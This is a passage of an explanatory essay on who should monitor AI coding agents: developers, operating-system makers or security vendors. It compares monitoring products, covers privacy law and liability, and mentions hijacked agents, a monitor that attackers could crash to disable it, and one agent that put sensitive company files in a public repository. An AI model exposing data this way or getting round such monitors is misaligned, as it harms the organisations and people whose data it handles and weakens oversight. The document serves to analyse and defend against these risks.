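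According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Macs and Linux machines escaped the 2024 outage because the company's sensors on those systems don't use the faulty file. The outage therefore didn't test Apple's policy of closing the kernel to outside software, although Stratechery argued that closed kernels had protected both Macs and Linux machines. Keeping sensors out of the kernel should still limit the damage from a similar fault.

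The three systems also differ in who decides what a sensor can observe. Apple and Microsoft each define the events that their interfaces report. On Linux, a security company can write its own eBPF program and attach it to many points in the kernel or in other programs. This let AgentSight's developers copy prompts without waiting for an operating-system maker to add an event for them.

### When a monitor blocks too much

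A sensor in user mode can still make a computer unusable. Suppose a security company writes a rule to stop agents from running unknown scripts, but the rule also matches a program that Windows needs for signing in. The kernel would keep running, but nobody could sign in. Microsoft's startup recovery might help, since it covers faulty rules as well as faulty sensors.

A fault in a monitor that works only through an agent's hooks would usually do less damage. Suppose a faulty rule denies every command for 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file, at the invented company whose agents run 400,000 commands a day. If the commands are spread evenly over the day, the monitor would block about 22,000 of them. Many programmers would be annoyed, but their laptops would stay online and could download a corrected rule. The main exception is an agent interrupted during a delicate task,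 such as moving a customer database, because the task could be left half finished.

The company also has to decide what agents should do if the monitor crashes. If they carry on, the company loses its protection, and an attacker has a reason to crash the monitor. If they stop, a fault in the monitor halts everyone's agents. For most coding work, stopping seems better, because a programmer can usually wait an hour or finish the job by hand. A hospital that used agents to schedule operations might reasonably let them continue, at least for routine actions.

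### What the new interfaces report about agents

None of the four areas Microsoft names includes prompts or tool calls, so events from those areas alone don't close the semantic gap. Microsoft gives the four as examples, so the platform may cover others, and Microsoft could add more. Apple's framework also reports system events rather than an agent's conversation.

Sensors from companies other than Microsoft should be able to recognise an agent that has its own Windows account. For agents that share the user's account, it isn't clear whether the platform passes on the tags that Windows can attach to their processes. If Defender alone could read these tags, it would have a considerable advantage on programmers' laptops.

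The 2009 commitment might then matter again. It covers interfaces used by Microsoft Security Essentials, Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010 and their successors. Defender's antivirus software looks like a successor, but Microsoft could argue that its newer monitoring of agents is a different product.

The commitment probably wouldn't help with hooks, because they belong to the agent program and not to Windows. A security company that uses hooks to get prompts and tool calls depends on the agent's developer. Claude Code's hooks are available to Microsoft's competitors too, and CrowdStrike (2026) announced a product in November that combines agent hooks with its endpoint sensor and network inspection. But if a developer removed a hook or reduced the information it provides, every monitor that relied on it would lose that information.

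The Windows platform concentrates on system events, perhaps because of how Microsoft developed it. According to Geller, about 100 companies belong to the Microsoft Virus Initiative, but only a dozen or so worked closely on the changes, and their employees had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft asked security companies to list their products' existing features so that it could preserve them outside the kernel. This is a sensible way to replace kernel drivers, but it favours information that security products already used, and those products could never get an agent's prompts directly from the Windows kernel.

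## Who should run the monitoring

Agent developers, operating-system makers and independent security companies can each observe or control a different part of what an agent does. None can do all the monitoring alone, but each has a good argument for running it.

### The case for agent developers

Developers have the information that Elastic's researchers lacked when they investigated the programmer's Mac. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* argues that ordinary security logs don't show why Codex did something or what the user wanted, and that Codex's own records can help fill that gap. OpenAI sells Codex and so has an interest in presenting it as easy to supervise, but the argument applies to any agent.

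A developer can also repair the agent. Suppose attackers find wording that reliably hijacks Codex. A security company can write a rule against that wording, but OpenAI can train the model to resist the trick or change how Codex handles text from the web. Every customer then gets the repair.

Developers that run the model on their own servers also receive prompts from everyone who uses it, including attackers like the one who broke into Mexican government agencies.

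Anthropic and OpenAI, though, mostly leave everyday monitoring to their business customers and give them the records to do it. Administrators can turn on Claude Code's activity log for all their users through a managed settings file. Anthropic keeps this log separate from the operational data it collects for itself. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a similar export for Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The export covers prompts, model requests, tool use and errors, but it's available only on Team and Enterprise plans, so individual subscribers can't use it.

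OpenAI's *Managed configuration* divides an administrator's settings for Codex into requirements and managed defaults. Users can't override requirements, which can cover the approval policy, the sandbox, web search and hooks. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session. According to PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, the log export is a default, so a company that wants to be sure of its records has to add a required hook.

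OpenAI's *Governance* describes another source of records, a Compliance API that exports Codex logs for security and legal work. PromptArmor, a security company, says the API doesn't cover Codex when it runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI may have changed this since, so a company should check with a test session before relying on the API.

The main weakness of this option is coverage. If a company's programmers used Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three different developers would monitor the three agents, but nobody would monitor a script that a programmer wrote around a downloaded model. Each developer would also have to report its own product's failures.

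### The case for operating-system makers

Windows can block an AI agent from opening a folder of private keys, whichever company made the agent and even if nobody has noticed an attack. Security companies can block actions too, but they do it through interfaces that the operating-system maker designs.

Operating-system makers can also protect people who have no security team. Suppose a retired teacher installs a personal agent to sort email and family photos. Even a perfectly accurate alarm wouldn't help much, because the teacher wouldn't know how to respond. Built-in safe limits would help much more, and the operating system is a good place to build them in because it is the one piece of software that every such computer has.

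Such a service is possible but mostly doesn't exist yet. Microsoft's controls for agents mostly come with Defender for Endpoint and Intune, which companies buy. Execution Containers could protect the teacher only if the agent's developer had chosen to use them.

Microsoft sells Windows, security products and GitHub Copilot, and it has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026) reports that it is also building "Guardian Agents" to monitor AI systems inside businesses. A customer could therefore get an agent, an operating system and a monitor all from Microsoft.

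Intune's access limits first covered agents from GitHub and OpenAI. Those developers may have been ready first, although the order looks like favouritism. Defender's checks on prompts and tool calls covered Anthropic's Claude Code from the start.

### The case for independent security companies

CrowdStrike (2026) calls the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". It argues that agents are dangerous when they act, and that they act on computers where its sensor is already running. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that the sensor detects more than 1,800 AI applications, which have nearly 160 million installations among customers.

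CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) adds that the company can monitor agents at the operating-system level without making deals with their developers, and can use an anomaly at one customer to help protect the others. For example, an attack on Cursor at one company could lead to a rule that protects Claude Code users at another. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor's developer could easily provide that protection alone.

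The claim that no deals are needed probably applies more to system events than to prompts. In its launch post for Falcon Guardian, an agent-monitoring product, CrowdStrike (2026) says it can link prompts to the system actions that follow for "supported agents".

SentinelOne's Chris Corde told Alspach that only companies with EDR, or other software that always runs on the computer, can really monitor AI agents. Many competitors use network gateways, which inspect traffic between an agent and its model but miss what the agent does to files. Corde is right about the files but wrong to say that Claude's model is embedded on the user's device. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so a gateway that can decrypt the traffic could read the whole conversation.

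Corde says the real benefit comes from monitoring for "drift from intent", when an agent starts doing things its user didn't want. SentinelOne's new product connects the prompt to the actions that follow. Drift is the right thing to look for, but it is hard to detect. Argus, the research tool that also compares actions with the request, missed many attacks.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks expands AI agent security project* that Palo Alto Networks warns about "agentic insiders", a company's own agents, which have access to its data and systems much as employees do. If that comparison is fair, leaving an agent's developer to monitor it could create a conflict of interest, similar to that of a temp agency investigating the workers it supplied.

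### What the 2026 products record

Palo Alto Networks bought the company Koi for its agent-monitoring software. *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) explains that Koi groups an agent's activity into sessions. Each session shows the user's account, the models and add-ons in use, and a timeline of commands, file access and blocked actions. Administrators can set Koi to block an action or to ask the user to approve it. When Koi blocks an action, the agent's chat window shows the reason, and the programmer can request an exception there.

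Frontier's *Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR One Makes AI Agents an Endpoint Security* (2026) describes a newer product that combines this technology with the company's EDR in one sensor. SentinelOne's product is also new and began early access on October 21, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026). In March, Security Boulevard's *SentinelOne Announces AI Agent Security, Red Teaming, and Auto Investigation GA* (2026) covered an earlier SentinelOne product that enforces a company's policies on agents and can automatically correct unauthorised behaviour.

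| Product | What it records | What it can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian | Prompts, identities, skills, tool calls and the system actions that follow | Banned types of agent and harmful actions | Introduced September 1 |
| SentinelOne's Singularity Agentic Detection and Response | Prompts and the actions that follow | Unintended or malicious actions | Early access from October 21 |
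| Palo Alto Networks' Koi | Accounts, models, add-ons, commands and file access, by session | Actions that break the customer's policy | In use by August |
| Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR One | Agents' sessions, alongside ordinary endpoint activity | Actions that break policy, before they run | Announced October 19 |

In their product announcements, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks describe features at length but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Frontier points out that nobody has independently confirmed what Cortex XDR One can do.

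CrowdStrike reports that agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do on the computers its threat hunters monitor. But a lead is only something worth checking, and one of CrowdStrike's examples involves no attacker. An agent had to share some data, so it put sensitive company files in a public file-sharing repository.

### How the candidates compare

| | Agent developer | Operating-system maker | Independent security company |
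|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Its own agent's prompts, replies and tool calls, but little of what a script does later | System events from every program, and prompts from some agents | System events where it has a sensor, and prompts from some agents |
| Independence from the agent | Low | High, except for its own agents | Fairly high |
| Coverage | Its own agents, including those on attackers' computers | Agents on its own operating system | Agents on several systems, but only at paying customers |
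| Power to stop an action | Can refuse a request, suspend an account or change the agent | Can deny access to files and networks | Can block through hooks, its sensor or a gateway |
| Damage from a faulty monitor | Could stop everyone using that agent | Could affect every computer with that system | Could affect every customer, as in 2024 |
| Incentive | To make agents seem safe | To favour its own agents and security products | To make agents seem dangerous |

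The last row is a little unfair to all of them. Anthropic would lose customers if hijacked agents kept stealing their passwords, and CrowdStrike would lose customers if it kept interrupting their programmers for no reason. But the incentives still affect borderline judgments, such as whether to describe an agent that copied a password store as helpful, careless or compromised.

The security companies also have a conflict of interest, because they have AI products of their own. CrowdStrike sells agents under the name Charlotte AI, Palo Alto Networks sells an agent platform called AgentiX, and SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* describes automated investigations that use the company's own models. These products mostly help security teams and don't compete with Claude Code, so the conflict is milder than Microsoft's. Still, a customer that uses Charlotte AI may not want CrowdStrike alone to judge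 whether those agents have misbehaved.

Some security companies depend on the developers whose agents they monitor. Telecompaper's *Palo Alto debuts agentic offensive platform with access to Claude Mythos* describes a Palo Alto Networks service that uses restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI to fix security flaws. If Palo Alto Networks found an embarrassing fault in Claude Code, it might worry about losing access to Anthropic's models. There's no sign that this has affected its work, but customers should know about the relationship.

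### What the records reveal about employees

Prompts can be much more personal than commands. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a test and then, in the same window, ask how to tell a manager about a cancer diagnosis. A monitor that stores full prompts would keep both requests.

Koi flags sessions in which an employee uses a coding agent with a personal account. It detects them by comparing the account's email domain with the company's. Palo Alto Networks reasonably warns that the agent may send the company's code to the personal account, and that the AI provider may train its models on conversations from personal plans. But to find these sessions, the company has to collect information about an employee's own account. The company could block the account without storing anything the employee typed.

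DTEX sells software for detecting threats from employees. Its *AI agent oversight with endpoint behavioral intelligence* describes tracing an agent's actions to a prompt and a user, distinguishing work that a person supervised from work the agent did alone, and calculating risk scores that reflect changes in behaviour. This monitoring could help find a hijacked agent, but the same records could also show a manager how much of an employee's work the agent does.

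Several organisations may be able to read a prompt. The model's developer needs the text to run the model, and the employer's security team and a security company may each collect a copy. CrowdStrike offers a service in which its analysts assess intent and distinguish legitimate AI behaviour from malicious activity. They probably need to read at least some prompts to do that well.

Deleting one copy doesn't delete the others. Claude Code normally clears old transcripts from the user's computer, but a copy that the company has exported stays until someone deletes it. CrowdStrike promises "default retention" for agent records in its launch post but doesn't say how many days that means.

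### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for collecting these records. Consent usually isn't a valid basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Most companies would rely on their legitimate interest in security, which the GDPR recognises as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A company that stores every prompt would have to explain why storing only commands and file paths wasn't enough.

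The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive information such as health, religion and trade-union membership. A legitimate interest in security isn't enough on its own to justify processing this information. The question about the cancer diagnosis would fall under this rule, which is a strong reason not to store the text of prompts by default.

The employer also has to tell employees what data it collects, why, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. Because this is systematic monitoring of people who depend on the employer, the employer will usually need to formally assess the risks before monitoring starts. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, including prompts.

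A security company normally handles the records on the employer's behalf and may use them only as the employer instructs. CrowdStrike promises to use an anomaly found at one customer to protect others, which could complicate this. If CrowdStrike used identifiable records for its own purposes, it would probably need its own legal basis. It could largely avoid the problem by sharing only the technical pattern of an attack, without anything that identifies a person.

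The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping personal data but requires companies to delete it when they no longer need it for its purpose. France's data-protection authority generally recommends keeping activity logs for six months to a year. Companies should probably delete full prompts sooner because they reveal more.

Employment law adds further limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded a man's messages on an account he had set up to answer customers. Some were private messages to his fiancée and brother, and the employer dismissed him for personal use of the internet. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether he had been warned, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer that reads the prompts its employees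 write to AI agents should expect courts to ask much the same questions.

In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say when the company introduces any technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts look at what the technology can do, so this rule applies even if the employer says it will use the records only for security. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

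The EU's AI Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that gives each employee a risk score could well fall into this category, though one that only looks for hijacked agents may not. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them.

A reasonable arrangement would be to keep commands and file paths for six months and leave transcripts on the employee's computer for 30 days. Analysts could open a transcript only if its session had triggered a serious alarm, and the system would record who opened it. This would probably have been enough for Elastic, which reconstructed the Claude Code session within days of the first alerts. Software that analyses data on the computer could reduce copying further. According to Frontier, Palo Alto Networks'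 sensor can check scripts with small language models without sending the scripts to the cloud.

### Dividing the work

One way to combine the candidates' strengths is to have developers provide standard records, the operating system enforce limits, and an outside company review the records. The owner of the computer would choose the reviewer. Hanah-Marie Darley, whose company Geordie sells governance tools for agents, makes a similar argument for shared responsibility in *Rethinking Security*. She writes that endpoint tools are still vital but that no single layer can carry full accountability.

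This would have helped a great deal in Elastic's case, because the reviewer would have had the programmer's request and the pages Claude Code read, and could probably have worked out who wanted the tunnel. It would also work well when Codex tries to open Ana's private keys. Windows would refuse at once, and the reviewer could look into the reason later.

It would work less well against harm that the limits allow, such as a back door in Ana's shop, because the reviewer would have to notice that nobody had asked for the change.

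The plan fails completely when the computer's owner is the attacker. The Mexican operator, for example, wouldn't have hired a reviewer. Developers therefore need to keep looking for misuse of their own services, whatever their customers do. The plan also doesn't fully cover a home-made agent running a downloaded model, because no developer provides its records. The only protections would be the operating system's limits and an ordinary sensor.

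The split has one clear advantage over giving everything to a single company, because if the reviewer's service fails, the limits still protect the private keys and programmers can keep working. But a reviewer that only reads records afterwards can't prevent a theft that takes one second. It would need a way to hold a few risky actions, such as sending files to a new address, and to stop a session that looks hijacked.

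Whoever runs the monitoring should rarely need to do more than stop a single agent session. CrowdStrike advertises a "kill switch" that cuts off access to chosen AI models and providers through its gateway. If someone blocked a provider by mistake, every agent that reached it through the gateway would stop working. The switch also wouldn't stop a malicious script that an agent had already started. A company should probably try stopping the single session first, and require two people to approve using the kill switch.

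### Who would have to agree

Claude Code, Cowork and Codex can already export records through OpenTelemetry, so a reviewer can receive them in the same way. But the contents of those records may still differ. One agent might record who approved an action while another records only that the action ran. The OpenTelemetry project has worked on common names for AI activity, but developers don't have to use them or include every field a reviewer needs.

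Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the makers of smaller agents would have to agree on the minimum that every agent should record. This could include the request, where each piece of outside text came from, each tool call, who approved it and the process it started. They would also have to keep the format stable, so that updates didn't remove information the reviewer relies on. Large customers could push for this by refusing to buy agents that don't provide such a record.

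Microsoft and Apple would have to give outside reviewers the information their systems have about agents, including refused requests and the labels that identify an agent's processes. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act may already help with Windows. It requires Microsoft to give other companies free access to the same Windows features that its own services use, though Microsoft can take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the system. If Defender uses the labels, a security company could argue that the act covers them. The act's rules for operating systems don't currently apply to macOS.

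Security companies would have to accept that customers can leave. CrowdStrike says agents generate far more telemetry than people or ordinary applications, and customers can save a lot of money by storing it in CrowdStrike's own system instead of paying another company to ingest it. This may be a good deal, but it makes changing reviewers harder. Before signing a contract, a customer should make sure it can export its records.

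No European law seems to require the whole arrangement. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but an ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk. The act also doesn't give an outside security company a right to the records.

### Who answers for a missed attack or a mistaken block

The contract usually determines who pays when a security product fails, and it often protects the vendor. After the 2024 outage, Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to go ahead, so such limits don't necessarily protect the vendor from larger claims.

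A missed attack is harder to blame on anyone, because no security company promises to catch everything. If a hijacked agent sends out customers' personal data, the employer generally has to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, whoever ran the monitor. People who suffer harm can claim compensation under the GDPR. If the employer and the security company were both responsible for the harm, a victim can claim the full amount from either one, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves.

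Blame for a mistaken block should depend on who made the decision that caused it. Suppose a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database. The security company should bear most of the blame if it sent out a faulty rule, and the employer should if it turned on a strict rule without testing it. Palo Alto Networks offers an "Impact Check" that shows which programs and computers a new blocking policy would affect. The check covers policies for programs, not an agent's individual actions, but an employer that skipped even this check would have a weaker case.

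Koi can ask the user to approve an action, which makes it less clear who is responsible if the action causes harm. An employee who approves a harmful action may have had two seconds to read a command they didn't understand. The employer shouldn't be able to pass responsibility to the employee just because they clicked "yes".

Consumers in the EU will soon also be able to claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence, under new product-liability rules for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The rules cover the loss of personal data files as well as physical harm, so the retired teacher might have a claim if a defective monitor or agent destroyed the family photos. They don't cover data people use for work, so a company like Ana's would still depend mainly on its contracts.

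Dividing the work between three parties could leave each blaming the others. If the reviewer misses a theft by a hijacked agent, it may say that the developer's record was incomplete, and the developer may say that the operating system should have blocked the theft. To settle the dispute, the owner would need to keep the record that the reviewer received, the limits in force at the time, and the version of the rule that allowed or blocked the action. Frontier advises companies to decide in advance who maintains the policies, investigates sessions and authorises exceptions. The contracts should name the same people and say who pays if the reviewer never received the record.
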